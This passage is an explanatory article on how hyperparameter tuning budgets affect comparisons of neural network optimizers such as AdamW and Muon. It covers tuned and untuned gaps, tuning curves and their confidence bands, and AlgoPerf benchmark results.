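# Hyperparameter tuning budgets in comparisons of training methods, and when a line search can replace a grid search

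## What a comparison of training methods measures

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits a body of example data. The central part of a training method, the procedure for adjusting the weights, is usually an optimizer, a rule that turns the network's current errors into a change to each weight. Researchers have proposed many optimizers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) cites a published list of well over a hundred, most of which hardly anyone uses. To find out whether a new optimizer is worth adopting, researchers train the same network with it and with an established method, then compare the results. The outcome depends partly on how well they set each method's hyperparameters, numbers that someone has to choose before training starts.

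In *AdaMuon*, Si, Zhang and Shen (2025) ran a fairly typical comparison. They trained GPT-2, an older language model, at four sizes with each of three optimizers: AdamW, long the standard choice for training language models; Muon, which dates from 2024; and AdaMuon, a variant of Muon. They gave all three the same learning rate, the hyperparameter that scales every change to the weights, and ran the comparison at 0.0006 and at 0.001. Muon and AdaMuon beat AdamW at every size. For the largest model at 0.001, Muon's training curve is stable, while AdamW's error spikes several times and AdamW needs much more training to reach the same target.

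Muon may be the better method. Or a learning rate of 0.001 may suit Muon and be too high for AdamW, as the spikes suggest. Some of the difference could also be luck, since training is random and a second pair of runs would give slightly different results. The same experiment provides some evidence for the second explanation. Muon's gain in training efficiency over AdamW was 22 to 29% at the lower learning rate and 25 to 50% at the higher one, so the size of its lead depends on which learning rate the experimenters chose. The gain at 0.0006 could also be partly due to the learning rate, because neither value is necessarily the best for AdamW. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in learning control policies from recorded data, where it is hard to know whether an improvement comes from the algorithm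 or from "the comparison surrounding it".

People make expensive decisions on evidence of this kind. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on the Tucano 2 project to build language models for Portuguese, compares one pilot run of AdamW with one run of AdamW and Muon combined, on about 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and with the same schedule for raising and lowering the learning rate. The combined run was steadier on a measure of how much the training signal fluctuates (0.077 against 0.191), and the developers adopted the combination for the full training. That may well have been the right choice, but the pilot did not test whether AdamW would have been just as steady at a lower learning rate or on a second run.

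### What goes into a training run

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. For a language model, the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. At each step of training, the computer calculates the loss on a small batch of examples. It also calculates the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The optimizer then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

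Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, write AdamW's rule as follows:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η · m_t / (√v_t + ε) − η · λ · w_t

Here w_t is a weight at step t, η is the learning rate, m_t is a running average of that weight's recent gradients, v_t is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v_t cancels the scale of the gradients, so one step moves a weight by roughly η at most.

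If the learning rate η is too small, training runs out of data or time before the loss gets low. If it is too large, the loss jumps or climbs without limit. *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures* (Bengio, 2012) gives a rule of thumb for plain gradient descent that the best learning rate is usually within a factor of two of the largest one that does not make training diverge. If something similar holds for other optimizers, using the same learning rate for all of them is risky, because a value just below the largest stable rate for one optimizer can make another diverge.

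The learning rate normally changes during a run according to a schedule. A common schedule raises it from near zero over the first few percent of training (the warmup) and then lowers it gradually. When researchers quote a single learning rate for such a run, they mean the peak.

The last term in the rule is weight decay, with strength λ. At every step it removes a fraction η · λ of each weight, which is one ten-thousandth when η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which limits how closely the network can fit chance patterns in its training data. An older form, which Bengio describes, adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, whereas AdamW shrinks the weights directly.

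Batch size is the number of examples (for language models, often the number of tokens) used to compute each gradient. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, but the optimizer takes fewer steps on the same amount of data.

Finally, a run depends on its seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The seed fixes the starting weights and, in most set-ups, the order in which the network sees the data, so two runs that differ only in the seed end with somewhat different losses.

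A configuration is one complete choice of values for all the hyperparameters. An AdamW configuration includes η, λ, the schedule, the batch size, and the constants that set how quickly old gradients fade from the running averages. A Muon configuration shares some of these hyperparameters but has two learning rates instead of one, because Muon updates only the large weight matrices inside the network and AdamW updates the remaining weights with a separate learning rate.

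The same learning rate produces steps of different sizes in Muon and AdamW. For each weight matrix, Muon replaces the running average of the gradients with an approximately orthogonal matrix, roughly one that rotates without stretching. In a 256-by-256 orthogonal matrix, a typical entry has a size of about 1/16, while the corresponding entry of AdamW's update, before multiplying by the learning rate, can be as large as about 1. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) selected each optimizer's learning rate separately on four tasks. They chose 0.010 for Muon's matrices on all four, and for AdamW they chose 0.001 on one and 0.0003 on the other three. Using 0.001 for both, though seemingly fair, would have given Muon a tenth of its selected learning rate.

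### Validation data and test data

Users want a network that does well on data it has not seen, not just one with a low loss on the training data. Researchers therefore set some data aside before training, normally in two portions used for different purposes.

Researchers train with several configurations, measure the loss of each on the validation data and keep the best. As Bengio notes, data used to select hyperparameters can no longer give an unbiased estimate of performance. Suppose twenty configurations were equally good and their validation losses differed only by chance. The researcher would still pick the one with the lowest loss, and that loss would make it look better than it is, because the choice favours lucky runs. The test data gives an unbiased estimate, provided that it plays no part in any choice.

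Akhtar and colleagues, for example, trained 23 configurations of each optimizer on each task, with one seed and in shortened runs, and picked the one with the lowest validation loss averaged over the run. They then trained the chosen configurations at full length with five seeds. They used the test data only once, after fixing all the choices and the analysis. They acknowledge that the weak point is selecting configurations with a single seed. A different seed might have selected a different configuration, and they did not measure how often that would happen.

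### What "A beats B" leaves out

R(method, configuration, seed) is the loss on held-out data at the end of a training run with that method, configuration and seed. Lower is better. The network, the data and the length of training also affect R, but they are the same for both methods, so the notation omits them.

"Method A beats method B" specifies only the first of the three inputs. It must also specify how the other two are handled before an experiment can test it.

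The usual way to handle the seed is to train several times and average the results. R̄(A, c) denotes the average result of method A at configuration c. Bengio suggests that someone with spare computing power retrain the best few configurations with 5 to 10 seeds, which can improve performance slightly. That makes sense for a person who needs one good network. In a comparison of methods, keeping the best run would favour whichever method got more attempts, and the average is closer to what the next user of the method should expect.

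The configuration is harder to account for. The numbers below, invented for illustration, give the seed-averaged loss of a new method (A) and AdamW (B) at three learning rates, with everything else equal.

| Learning rate | A (new method) | B (AdamW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 3.30 | 3.22 |
| 0.001 | 3.20 | 3.31 |
| 0.003 | 3.24 | 3.60 |

Method A beats method B by 0.11 when both use a learning rate of 0.001, but B wins by 0.08 when both use 0.0003. When each method uses its own best learning rate, A wins by 0.02. If the rate is picked at random from the three, A should win by 0.13 on average, since it is less sensitive to a bad choice. All four results are correct, but each compares the methods under a different rule for setting the learning rate.

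Two of these quantities matter most in what follows. The untuned gap is the difference between the methods at one shared configuration c₀:

untuned gap = R̄(B, c₀) − R̄(A, c₀)

The tuned gap is the difference when each method has its own best configuration, c*_A for A and c*_B for B:

tuned gap = R̄(B, c*_B) − R̄(A, c*_A)

With this order of subtraction, a positive gap favours A. In the table, the untuned gap at 0.001 is 0.11 and the tuned gap is 0.02. The terms "untuned gap" and "tuned gap" come from *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026), a study of a change to how Muon applies weight decay. According to Xin, researchers commonly run the new method and the baseline at one shared set of hyperparameters and report the difference, which is an untuned gap.

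The definitions make it possible to split up a result like the one for GPT-2. When there is one run per method at a shared configuration, the observed gap is the sum of the following parts:

- the tuned gap, which is the part due to the method;
- the untuned gap minus the tuned gap, which is the part due to the shared configuration suiting one method better than the other;
- the difference in luck between the two seeds.

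In the invented example the first part is 0.02 and the second is 0.09. A single pair of runs gives only the total.

The untuned gap is still useful for some purposes. A team that wants to replace AdamW with another optimizer in a working set-up, and change nothing else, would want to know the gap at its own configuration. But that gap is not a general fact about the two methods. A shared configuration also covers only the hyperparameters that both methods have, so the experimenter still has to choose the rest, such as Muon's second learning rate, separately.

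Researchers can't measure the tuned gap exactly because nobody knows the true c*. They know only the best configuration they tried, which depends on the search space (which hyperparameters vary, over what ranges and with what spacing) and on the tuning budget (how many training runs the search may use). If a team tries fifty configurations of its new method and three of the baseline, the difference between their best results reflects the unequal effort as well as the methods. Dahl and colleagues conclude that researchers have "no choice but to view the tuning protocol as part of the algorithm", so one optimizer with two different search procedures counts as two methods. The notation here keeps the method and the search separate, but a tuned gap still means little unless researchers also report the search that produced it.

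### Grid search, random search and line search

Grid search trains a model for every combination of hyperparameter values, with each hyperparameter's values taken from a fixed list. A typical exercise in the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) holds the batch size at 32 and the number of passes through the data at 150, trains one model for each pair of learning rate and weight decay, and keeps the pair with the lowest validation loss.

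Random search trains models with configurations drawn at random from the search space. Bengio recommends drawing values uniformly, or spacing them evenly, on a logarithmic scale, since learning rates of 0.01 and 0.011 will probably give similar results, while 0.001 and 0.002 could give quite different ones.

Line search varies one hyperparameter while holding the others fixed, keeps the best value, then moves on to the next. Repeating this cycle through all the hyperparameters until nothing improves is called coordinate descent. The three kinds of search require very different amounts of compute, and a line search can miss a configuration that a grid search would have found.

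In optimization theory, "line search" usually means something else: a way of choosing the length of each step within a single run. The best-known version uses the Armijo condition. Let L(w) be the loss at the current weights w, and g the gradient there. A step of length η is acceptable if

L(w − η · g) ≤ L(w) − c · η · ‖g‖²

where c is a constant between 0 and 1 and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. In words, the loss has to fall by at least a set fraction of what the slope predicts. The algorithm starts from a large η and multiplies it by a factor below 1 until the condition holds. *Painless Stochastic Gradient* (2019) adapts this to training on small batches, where every check costs an extra evaluation of the loss on the current batch. That kind of line search picks a new η at every step and needs no separate validation data. In the sense used here, each value of η (or of any other hyperparameter)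 costs a complete training run, and the validation loss at the end of the run decides whether to keep it.

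## Choosing the question and the tuning budget

The tuned gap compares each method at its own best configuration, which most users will never find. Someone who trains a network once, with whatever settings the software supplies, gains little from a method that would win after two hundred runs. "Which method is better?" can mean any of these:

- Which method gives the best result with its default settings?
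- Which method gives the best result after a search of k training runs?
- Which method gives the best result at the best configuration it has?

How methods compare at their default settings matters to people who can't run a hyperparameter search. They include beginners and teams whose models are so large that a single run can use most of their compute. This comparison differs from the untuned gap because each method has its own defaults.

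Most research groups need the answer for k runs, because they have a new dataset and a fixed amount of compute. A ranking after a hundred runs can mislead a group that has enough compute for only five. The best-configuration answer mainly helps people who study the methods themselves and want to know whether a new update rule has an advantage that tuning the old one can't match. It also suits an organisation that will reuse a configuration so often that the compute used to find it hardly matters.

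*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with two imaginary optimizers, E and F, each with one hyperparameter. E reaches the lower loss, but only in a narrow range of values. F is slightly worse at its best but does well at almost any value. E wins if the user already knows the right value, but F will usually win if the user can only try a few values at random.

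### The tuning curve

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the expected validation result of the best configuration found with each budget, from one run upwards. The tuning curve plots this expected result against the budget.

The calculation assumes random search. Take a score where higher is better, such as accuracy, and let F(y) be the probability that a randomly drawn configuration scores y or less. The best of k configurations scores y or less only if all k of them do. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

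P(best of k ≤ y) = F(y)^k

If 90% of configurations score 80 or less, the chance that ten runs all do so is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so ten runs have a 65% chance of finding something better than 80. For a loss, where lower is better, the chance that the best of k runs is y or less is 1 − (1 − F(y))^k, where F(y) is the fraction of configurations with a loss of y or less. The tuning curve plots the mean or median of the best result for each k.

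Two invented methods show how the curves can cross. Random configurations of method A give accuracies spread evenly between 60% and 75%. Those of method B spread evenly between 20% and 80%. So F(y) is (y − 60)/15 for A and (y − 20)/60 for B, and the mean of the best of k works out as follows:

- A: 60 + 15 · k/(k + 1)
- B: 20 + 60 · k/(k + 1)

| Runs (k) | A, expected best accuracy | B, expected best accuracy |
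|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| 4 | 72.0 | 68.0 |
| 8 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 16 | 74.1 | 76.5 |
| 64 | 74.8 | 79.1 |

Method A does better with fewer than eight runs, and method B does better with more than eight. B's best configuration is five points better than A's, but a group that can do only four runs should expect to do four points worse with B than with A. The default settings don't belong in this calculation, because somebody chose them from experience and they can be far better than a random draw.

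Dodge and colleagues found a crossing of this kind on a task that sorted sentences into five grades of sentiment. They drew 50 random configurations each for logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and a small convolutional neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 runs, and the neural network was better for larger budgets. Papers usually report only the best result for each method, which here would have been 40.5% for the network and 39.8% for logistic regression.

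Drawing the curve takes no extra training. The share of the N completed runs that scored y or less estimates F(y), and raising that share to the power k estimates the probability that the best of k runs scores y or less, for any budget k up to N. Fifty runs are enough to draw the curve for budgets from 1 to 50, though it is unreliable at the larger budgets.

### How far to trust an estimated curve

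Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that this estimate is biased downward, because the formula allows the same run to be drawn more than once among the k draws. With 50 runs and k = 50, it gives the best run only a 64% chance of being drawn, although a real search of 50 runs always includes its own best. They derived an unbiased alternative and found that the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed runs, gives poor confidence intervals here.

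The larger problem is that the result can depend on which configurations the search draws by chance. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, took data from Tang and colleagues on two kinds of neural text classifier and drew 25 search runs for each. In one sample, the more complex classifier overtook the simpler one after 20 runs by the original estimate and after 13 by the unbiased one. In a second sample of the same size, it never did, and a reader could not have told from either plot that the result depended on the sample.

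Lourie, Cho and He therefore put a confidence band around the curve. They start with a band that contains all of F with a chosen probability, such as 80%. Raising both edges to the power k gives a band for the best of k runs. The method makes no assumption about the shape of F. It works better for the median than for the mean, because a tiny chance of an extreme score can move the mean by any amount. The median is also easier to interpret, since half of all searches would do better and half worse.

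They tried the bands on two versions of DeBERTa, a language model that researchers adapt to tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. With 48 random runs for each version, the 80% bands did not overlap at any budget. Under a rule they call tentative, this is strong evidence that the newer version is better. The evidence would be fair if the bands overlapped but each excluded the other's central estimate, and weak if only one did.

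The bands need a lot of runs. For DeBERTa's successor, the upper edge was uninformative beyond a certain budget, which grew in proportion to the number of runs. At 80% confidence, bounding the curve for budgets of up to k runs takes about 6.25 × k runs, so 50 runs support a claim about budgets of up to 8, and a claim about a budget of 20 would need about 125.

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, get narrower bands by assuming a shape for the good end of F. They argue that near the best configuration, the loss surface is roughly a bowl with random noise on top. They trained 1,024 configurations in each of three settings (pretraining a language model, adapting one to a task, and classifying images), and the assumed shape fitted well across a third to a half of the search space. Using only 48 of the runs, they could extrapolate the curve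 with much tighter bands than the assumption-free method gives. Their method depends on the assumed shape and on a judgement by eye about where the bowl begins.

All these methods need independent random draws. Someone who tunes by hand, or with software that picks each configuration based on earlier results, may find a good configuration sooner but can't calculate a tuning curve this way. That is a good reason to use random search when comparing methods, even if another search would be better for building the final network.

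### Two older benchmarks of optimizers

Sivaprasad and colleagues applied the idea to optimizers. They tested variants of Adam (the forerunner of AdamW), Adagrad (an earlier optimizer that also rescales the gradient for each weight) and stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, which does not rescale it. Their nine tasks included image classification, sentiment analysis and predicting the next character in *War and Peace*. For each optimizer and task, they trained models with many random hyperparameter configurations. They then simulated many searches of k runs by drawing from these results and counted how often each optimizer produced the best one.

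Averaged over the tasks, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to perform best at every budget. Tuning all four of Adam's hyperparameters became relatively more useful as the budget grew. On the sentiment task, for example, tuning only the learning rate had about an 80% chance of being best at small budgets, while tuning all four was likely to help beyond 50 runs. On all the classification tasks, the versions with fewer tuned hyperparameters did better on average up to a budget of 16 runs. The SGD variants started about 20% behind Adam with a tuned learning rate, and more tuning narrowed the gap to about 10%.

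To get the search distributions, Sivaprasad and colleagues first ran a broad random search on the benchmark tasks, kept the configurations within 20% of the best result, and fitted one distribution per hyperparameter to them. They did not count this stage in the budget because others can reuse the distributions. That is reasonable, but it means their results for a budget of one run assume that the person tuning already has a good idea of where to look.

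In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) compared fifteen optimizers on eight problems, with four learning-rate schedules and budgets of 1, 25, 50 and 75 runs. The one-run budget used the default settings. They retrained the best configuration from each search with ten seeds, and the main benchmark took 53,760 runs in total. No optimizer was best in every setting, and none of the newer ones consistently beat Adam. They also found that trying several optimizers at their default settings and keeping the best works about as well as using the same compute to tune one optimizer. This makes trying several optimizers a serious alternative to a search for a user limited to fifteen runs.

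Both studies used small networks and predate Muon, so their rankings are now mainly of historical interest. But the ranking still depends on the tuning budget in the largest current benchmark.

### AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf is the benchmark that Dahl and colleagues designed to separate improvements in training methods from other changes. A submission may change the training method but not the network or the data. It has to reach a fixed validation target on fixed hardware, and its result is the time it takes. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, report results for version 1, which has nine workloads (a workload is a network, a dataset and a target):

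- predicting clicks on advertisements;
- reconstructing MRI scans;
- classifying images, with two different networks;
- recognising speech, with two different networks;
- predicting properties of molecules;
- translation;
- language modelling, which is new in this version.

The benchmark has two sets of rules. Under external tuning, the submitter supplies one search space or list of configurations for all workloads. The benchmark tries several configurations on each workload and counts the best one, which answers the question about k runs. Under self-tuning, the submitter supplies a single configuration for all nine workloads, in which only the batch size may differ between workloads, and gets 1.5 times as much time. The method may adjust its own hyperparameters during training, but any time it spends trying out settings counts. These rules come close to answering the question about default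 settings.

The two rules produced different winners in the first competition, whose results appeared in 2025. Distributed Shampoo, which treats each weight matrix as a whole, as Muon does, won under external tuning. Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages the weights over time instead of lowering the learning rate on a schedule, won under self-tuning.

#### Where good defaults come from

Good defaults come from tuning, as *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues, 2025) found on eight of the AlgoPerf workloads. The paper compared optimizers that set their own learning rate with AdamW and NAdamW, a close variant of AdamW that uses a look-ahead form of gradient averaging. At first, the self-adjusting optimizers ran with their inventors' published settings, while AdamW and NAdamW used a single configuration chosen from a search over all the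 workloads. Only one of the self-adjusting optimizers reached any target, on one workload.

The researchers then gave the more promising self-adjusting optimizers the same kind of search, with 200 configurations for each training length. Two of them, Prodigy and Mechanic, now reached the targets on four or five workloads. They finished slightly behind the AdamW-type baselines, so most of the original difference came from how well the defaults had been chosen. However, the researchers chose the defaults on the same workloads they used for the comparison, so those defaults might do worse on a new task.

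#### The 2026 leaderboard

The 2026 leaderboard has 13 self-tuning submissions. A submission's score is the fraction of workloads on which it reached the target within some multiple of the fastest submission's time, averaged over a range of multiples. A score of 1 would mean being fastest on every workload. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first with 0.568, reaching the target on six of the nine workloads. No submission reached the target for ResNet-50, one of the image classifiers, which suggests how hard it is to cover nine tasks with one configuration.

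The second-place submission, which scored 0.519, was labelled AdEMAMix. This optimizer adds to AdamW a second, much slower running average of past gradients, which it phases in during a warmup period. The submission set that period to 500,000 steps, but the workloads last roughly 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the slow average had no real effect and the submission was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. Another AdEMAMix submission that did switch on the slow average came twelfth with 0.246. Someone who read only the labels would have concluded that AdEMAMix beats AdamW.

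The genuine AdEMAMix submission was faster on language modelling, however, reaching the target in 27% of the allowed time, against 38% for the disguised AdamW. When the organisers made every target 10% easier, it rose from twelfth place to second, and the disguised AdamW fell from second to seventh. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of target as well as the choice of budget.

Muon appeared twice, in submissions written for different software frameworks, JAX and PyTorch. The PyTorch version scored 0.423 and the JAX version 0.285. Besides the framework, the submissions differed in their hyperparameters and in whether they used sharding, which here means dividing the work of orthogonalizing the weight matrices among the processors instead of having every processor repeat all of it. Kasimbeg and colleagues changed these things one at a time:

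| Muon version | Hyperparameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JAX, no sharding | from the JAX submission | 0.285 |
| PyTorch, no sharding | from the JAX submission | 0.297 |
| PyTorch, sharding | from the JAX submission | 0.314 |
| PyTorch, sharding | from the PyTorch submission | 0.423 |
| PyTorch, no sharding | from the PyTorch submission | 0.383 |

Going down the first four rows, sharding added 0.017 and the new hyperparameters added 0.109. The last row shows that this split depends on the order of the changes, although the new hyperparameters add more in either order. If they come first, they add 0.086 and sharding then adds 0.040, probably because faster steps help most when the configuration is good enough to reach the target in time.

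#### One hundred configurations of four optimizers

To study tuning directly, Kasimbeg and colleagues trained 100 configurations each of the optimizers NAdamW, Muon, AdEMAMix and DiLoCo on all nine workloads. DiLoCo runs AdamW for a number of steps, then makes a larger correction based on where those steps led. It was originally a method for training across machines that rarely communicate, but here it ran on a single worker.

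A run's score is the allowed time divided by the time it took to reach the target, so a score of 2 means training took half the allowed time. If a run missed the target, the researchers extrapolated its progress and gave it zero if it seemed to need more than twice the allowed time. They then averaged the scores over the nine workloads.

| | NAdamW | Muon | DiLoCo | AdEMAMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
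| Best configuration for each workload | 1.509 | 1.973 | 1.279 | 1.403 |
| Best single configuration for all workloads | 0.989 | 0.927 | 0.786 | 0.583 |
| Share of the per-workload score kept | 65.5% | 47.0% | 61.4% | 41.5% |
| Median configuration | 0 | 0.063 | 0.427 | 0 |
| Configurations scoring 0.2 or less | 70% | 71% | 1% | 85% |

Muon leads clearly when tuned for each workload, but NAdamW has a small lead when one configuration has to serve for all of them. The first result estimates what a 100-run search finds, and it partly reflects luck because it takes the best of those noisy runs. The second probably overstates how well the chosen configuration would do on a tenth workload, because all nine workloads were used to choose it.

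The researchers also repeatedly drew k of the 100 configurations at random to estimate a tuning curve for each optimizer. DiLoCo had the highest expected score for budgets of up to five runs, but NAdamW and Muon overtook it at larger budgets. AdEMAMix needed far more runs to get near its best score.

DiLoCo's lead at small budgets may reflect the search spaces more than the methods. Its learning rate varied only between 0.0003 and 0.001, a factor of about three. NAdamW's range covered a factor of 500, and Muon had a thousandfold range for one learning rate and a millionfold range for the multiplier that sets the other. With any optimizer, a random draw from a narrow range around good values will rarely fail. DiLoCo's leaderboard submission, which used one fixed configuration, came last.

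### What an equal budget is

All four optimizers in that experiment had 100 runs, but Muon's runs had to cover nine hyperparameters and DiLoCo's only five. There are at least three reasonable ways to make budgets equal (the same number of runs, the same compute, or the same thoroughness), and people who compare methods don't agree on which to use.

#### Equal runs

Giving every method the same number of configurations is simple and easy to report and check. Sivaprasad and colleagues used this budget because it keeps the draws independent, which the tuning-curve formula requires. They repeated the analysis with computing time as the budget and got almost the same pattern.

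The objection to equal runs is that they penalise methods with more hyperparameters. Kasimbeg and colleagues (2026) accept this penalty because users with a finite budget will face it too. That seems right for the question about k runs, provided that a method doesn't have to tune all its hyperparameters. Adam has four, but a user with ten runs can fix three and search only the learning rate, and by the results above will usually do better than by tuning all four. Schmidt and colleagues treat Adam with one tuned hyperparameter and Adam with several as different optimizers, although the update rule is the same. Under equal runs, then, whoever enters a method should be free to choose which hyperparameters to fix, but should choose before seeing the results.

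The number of hyperparameters a method has depends on how they are counted. Kasimbeg and colleagues give NAdamW three and Muon five where they report the results, but seven and nine where they list the search space. Some of NAdamW's seven, such as label smoothing (a way of softening the training targets), apply only to some workloads. A rule such as "ten runs per hyperparameter" would therefore give NAdamW anywhere from 30 to 70 runs.

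Dodge and colleagues point out that people have spent years narrowing the hyperparameter ranges for popular models, and that there may be no way to account for this. A 20-run search for AdamW starts from much better ranges than one for an optimizer published last month, which can favour the baseline. Choosing the baseline's ranges carelessly can favour the new method.

#### Equal compute

Comparing methods at equal numbers of runs ignores how long each run takes. In the sentiment experiment by Dodge and colleagues, logistic regression took 1.56 seconds to train and the neural network took 39 seconds, about 25 times as long, even though it ran on a faster type of processor. The network catches up after about 10 runs each, but logistic regression could have tried 250 configurations in the time those 10 network runs take. The network needs about 16 runs to reach an expected accuracy of 39.5%,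 while logistic regression had already found a configuration at 39.8% within 50 runs, or 78 seconds. The network therefore catches up later when the methods are compared at equal training time.

In another experiment, they compared ways of feeding word representations to a classifier, with time as the budget. The simplest representations were best for budgets under 2 hours, richer ones kept fixed were best from about 6 hours to a day, and richer ones adjusted during training were best at 10 days. An earlier study had recommended keeping the richer representations fixed, but these results support that only for budgets of about 6 hours to a day.

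Equal compute is the natural choice for anyone who pays for the compute, but the results then also depend on the quality of the code. The same version of Schedule-Free AdamW scored 0.568 on the AlgoPerf leaderboard in PyTorch and 0.441 in JAX. Optimizers such as Muon also do extra work per step, which matters more for some networks than for others. In JAX, Muon took almost twice as long per step as the reference on the click-prediction workload but about the same time on both speech workloads. However, when Kasimbeg and colleagues measured steps instead of time, no submission moved by more than one place. A sensible compromise is to report both the number of runs and the average compute per run, so that readers can convert one budget into the other.

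#### Equal thoroughness

To measure the gap between training methods at their best configurations, a researcher should continue each method's search until all the searches are equally close to the best results their methods can reach, however many runs that takes.

The 2025 theory of Lourie and colleagues gives an idea of how many that is. If the loss surface is bowl-shaped near the best configuration, the share of the search space within a distance d of the best loss is proportional to d^(γ/2). Here γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions in which moving away from the best configuration makes the loss worse. It is usually smaller than the number of hyperparameters in the search, because some of them hardly matter. To expect one hit among k runs, that share has to be about 1/k. Ignoring noise, the remaining distance to the best loss then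 shrinks like

d ∝ k^(−2/γ)

Halving the distance takes 2^(γ/2) times as many runs, which is twice as many for a method with two effective hyperparameters and eight times as many for one with six. A budget proportional to the number of hyperparameters would therefore still leave the more complicated method less thoroughly tuned.

The number of tuning runs needed also depends on the size of the network. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran random searches on language models of different sizes and measured the share of configurations whose loss came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable. The share was 7.9% for a model with 4 million parameters and 28.1% for one with 134 million. If a share q of configurations is good, the chance that k runs include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − q)^k. For a 95% chance, the small model needs 37 runs and the larger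 one needs 10. Researchers often compare methods on small models to save money, but small models need longer searches. When Lourie and colleagues measured how loss falls with model size, they could not see the regular pattern with 4 configurations per size. It was still unreliable with 16, clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256.

One objection to equal thoroughness is the compute it takes. Equal thoroughness also requires an estimate of the best achievable loss, which is uncertain for the same reasons as the tuning curve. And it hides how much tuning each method needs, which matters to users because a method that needs eight times as many runs to reach its best is worse for most people, even if that best is slightly better.

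#### Choosing a budget in practice

The tuning budget should depend on the question the comparison is meant to answer. A comparison for people who will use default settings should run each method at its published defaults and report who chose those defaults, on which tasks and with how much search. A comparison for people who can do about k tuning runs should give every method k runs or the same compute. A comparison of the methods' best configurations should continue each search until its tuning curve is nearly flat, and report how flat it is.

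A researcher who isn't sure which readers to serve can run one random search of N configurations per method and publish every score. Readers can then calculate the curve for their own budget, within the limits of the confidence bands. Such reporting was rare in 2019. Dodge and colleagues checked fifty papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Only 8% reported the ranges they searched, and only 10% reported how many configurations they tried.

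Sometimes the budgets can't be made equal, for example because the only published result for the baseline comes from a search too large to repeat. Dodge and colleagues describe a language model that others had tuned for 1,500 rounds. If a new method beats it after 50 runs, the result holds, because further tuning could only help the new method. If the new method loses, the result is inconclusive, since either the method or the smaller budget could be the reason. If one method has to be tuned less, it should therefore be the one the researcher is promoting.

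## What happens when the baseline is not tuned

In many published comparisons, the baseline gets less tuning than the new method, and in some it gets none. When both methods use the same configuration, the performance gap between them may differ from the gap after tuning each one. The size of that difference depends on where the shared configuration lies relative to each method's best one.

### Distance from the optimum

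Wen and colleagues trained language models with eleven optimizers and published the final loss at each learning rate they tried. One of them, Lion, moves every weight by the same amount at each step and uses the gradients only to choose the direction. The table compares Lion with AdamW on a model with 130 million parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common reference length called Chinchilla-optimal. The other hyperparameters stay at the values Wen and colleagues selected for each optimizer. A loss above 7 means training failed.

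| Learning rate | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | not run | 3.579 |
| 0.001 | not run | 3.549 |
| 0.002 | not run | 3.552 |
| 0.004 | 3.550 | 7.806 |
| 0.008 | 3.529 | 7.828 |
| 0.016 | 3.538 | not run |
| 0.032 | 7.781 | not run |

AdamW does best at a learning rate of 0.008 and Lion at 0.001, partly because Lion moves every weight by the full learning rate, while AdamW usually moves them by much less. If both used 0.004, AdamW would reach 3.550 and Lion would fail, although they differ by only 0.020 at their best learning rates. At 0.001, Lion would probably win, because AdamW is already worse at 0.004 than at 0.008.

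Near its lowest point, a loss curve is roughly bowl-shaped when the learning rate is on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the shared learning rate is d_A doublings away from method A's best value and d_B doublings away from method B's, and k_A and k_B measure how steep the bowls are. Each method's loss exceeds its minimum by about k · d², so

untuned gap ≈ tuned gap + k_B · d_B² − k_A · d_A²

The last two terms depend on the learning rate the researcher chose, and they can be large even if the tuned gap is zero. Because the distances are squared, the error grows quickly when the shared value is far from both optima. Suppose two equally steep bowls have their lowest points half a doubling apart. If the shared value is exactly right for A, the error is 0.25k. If it is two doublings too high for A and two and a half too high for B, the error is (6.25 − 4)k = 2.25k, nine times as much.

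At high learning rates the bowl is no longer a good approximation, because training fails. On a 520-million-parameter model, AdamW reached a loss of 3.110 at a learning rate of 0.004 and failed at 0.008. Mars, a variant of AdamW designed to reduce noise in the gradients, reached 3.101 at 0.008. If both had been run only at 0.008, AdamW would have appeared not to work at all, although its loss at 0.004 was only 0.009 higher than the loss Mars reached.

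### Scaled weight decay for Muon

In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Apte (2026) proposed changing how Muon applies weight decay. With the usual constant decay, step t removes a fraction η_t · λ of each weight, where η_t is the learning rate at that step. With scaled decay, it removes η_t² · λ / η_max, where η_max is the peak learning rate. The two rules are identical at the peak, but scaled decay weakens faster as the learning rate falls. Apte argues that constant decay keeps shrinking the weights late in training, when this no longer helps. In the largest experiment, the typical size of a weight fell by about 60% from its peak under constant decay but stayed nearly level under scaled decay.

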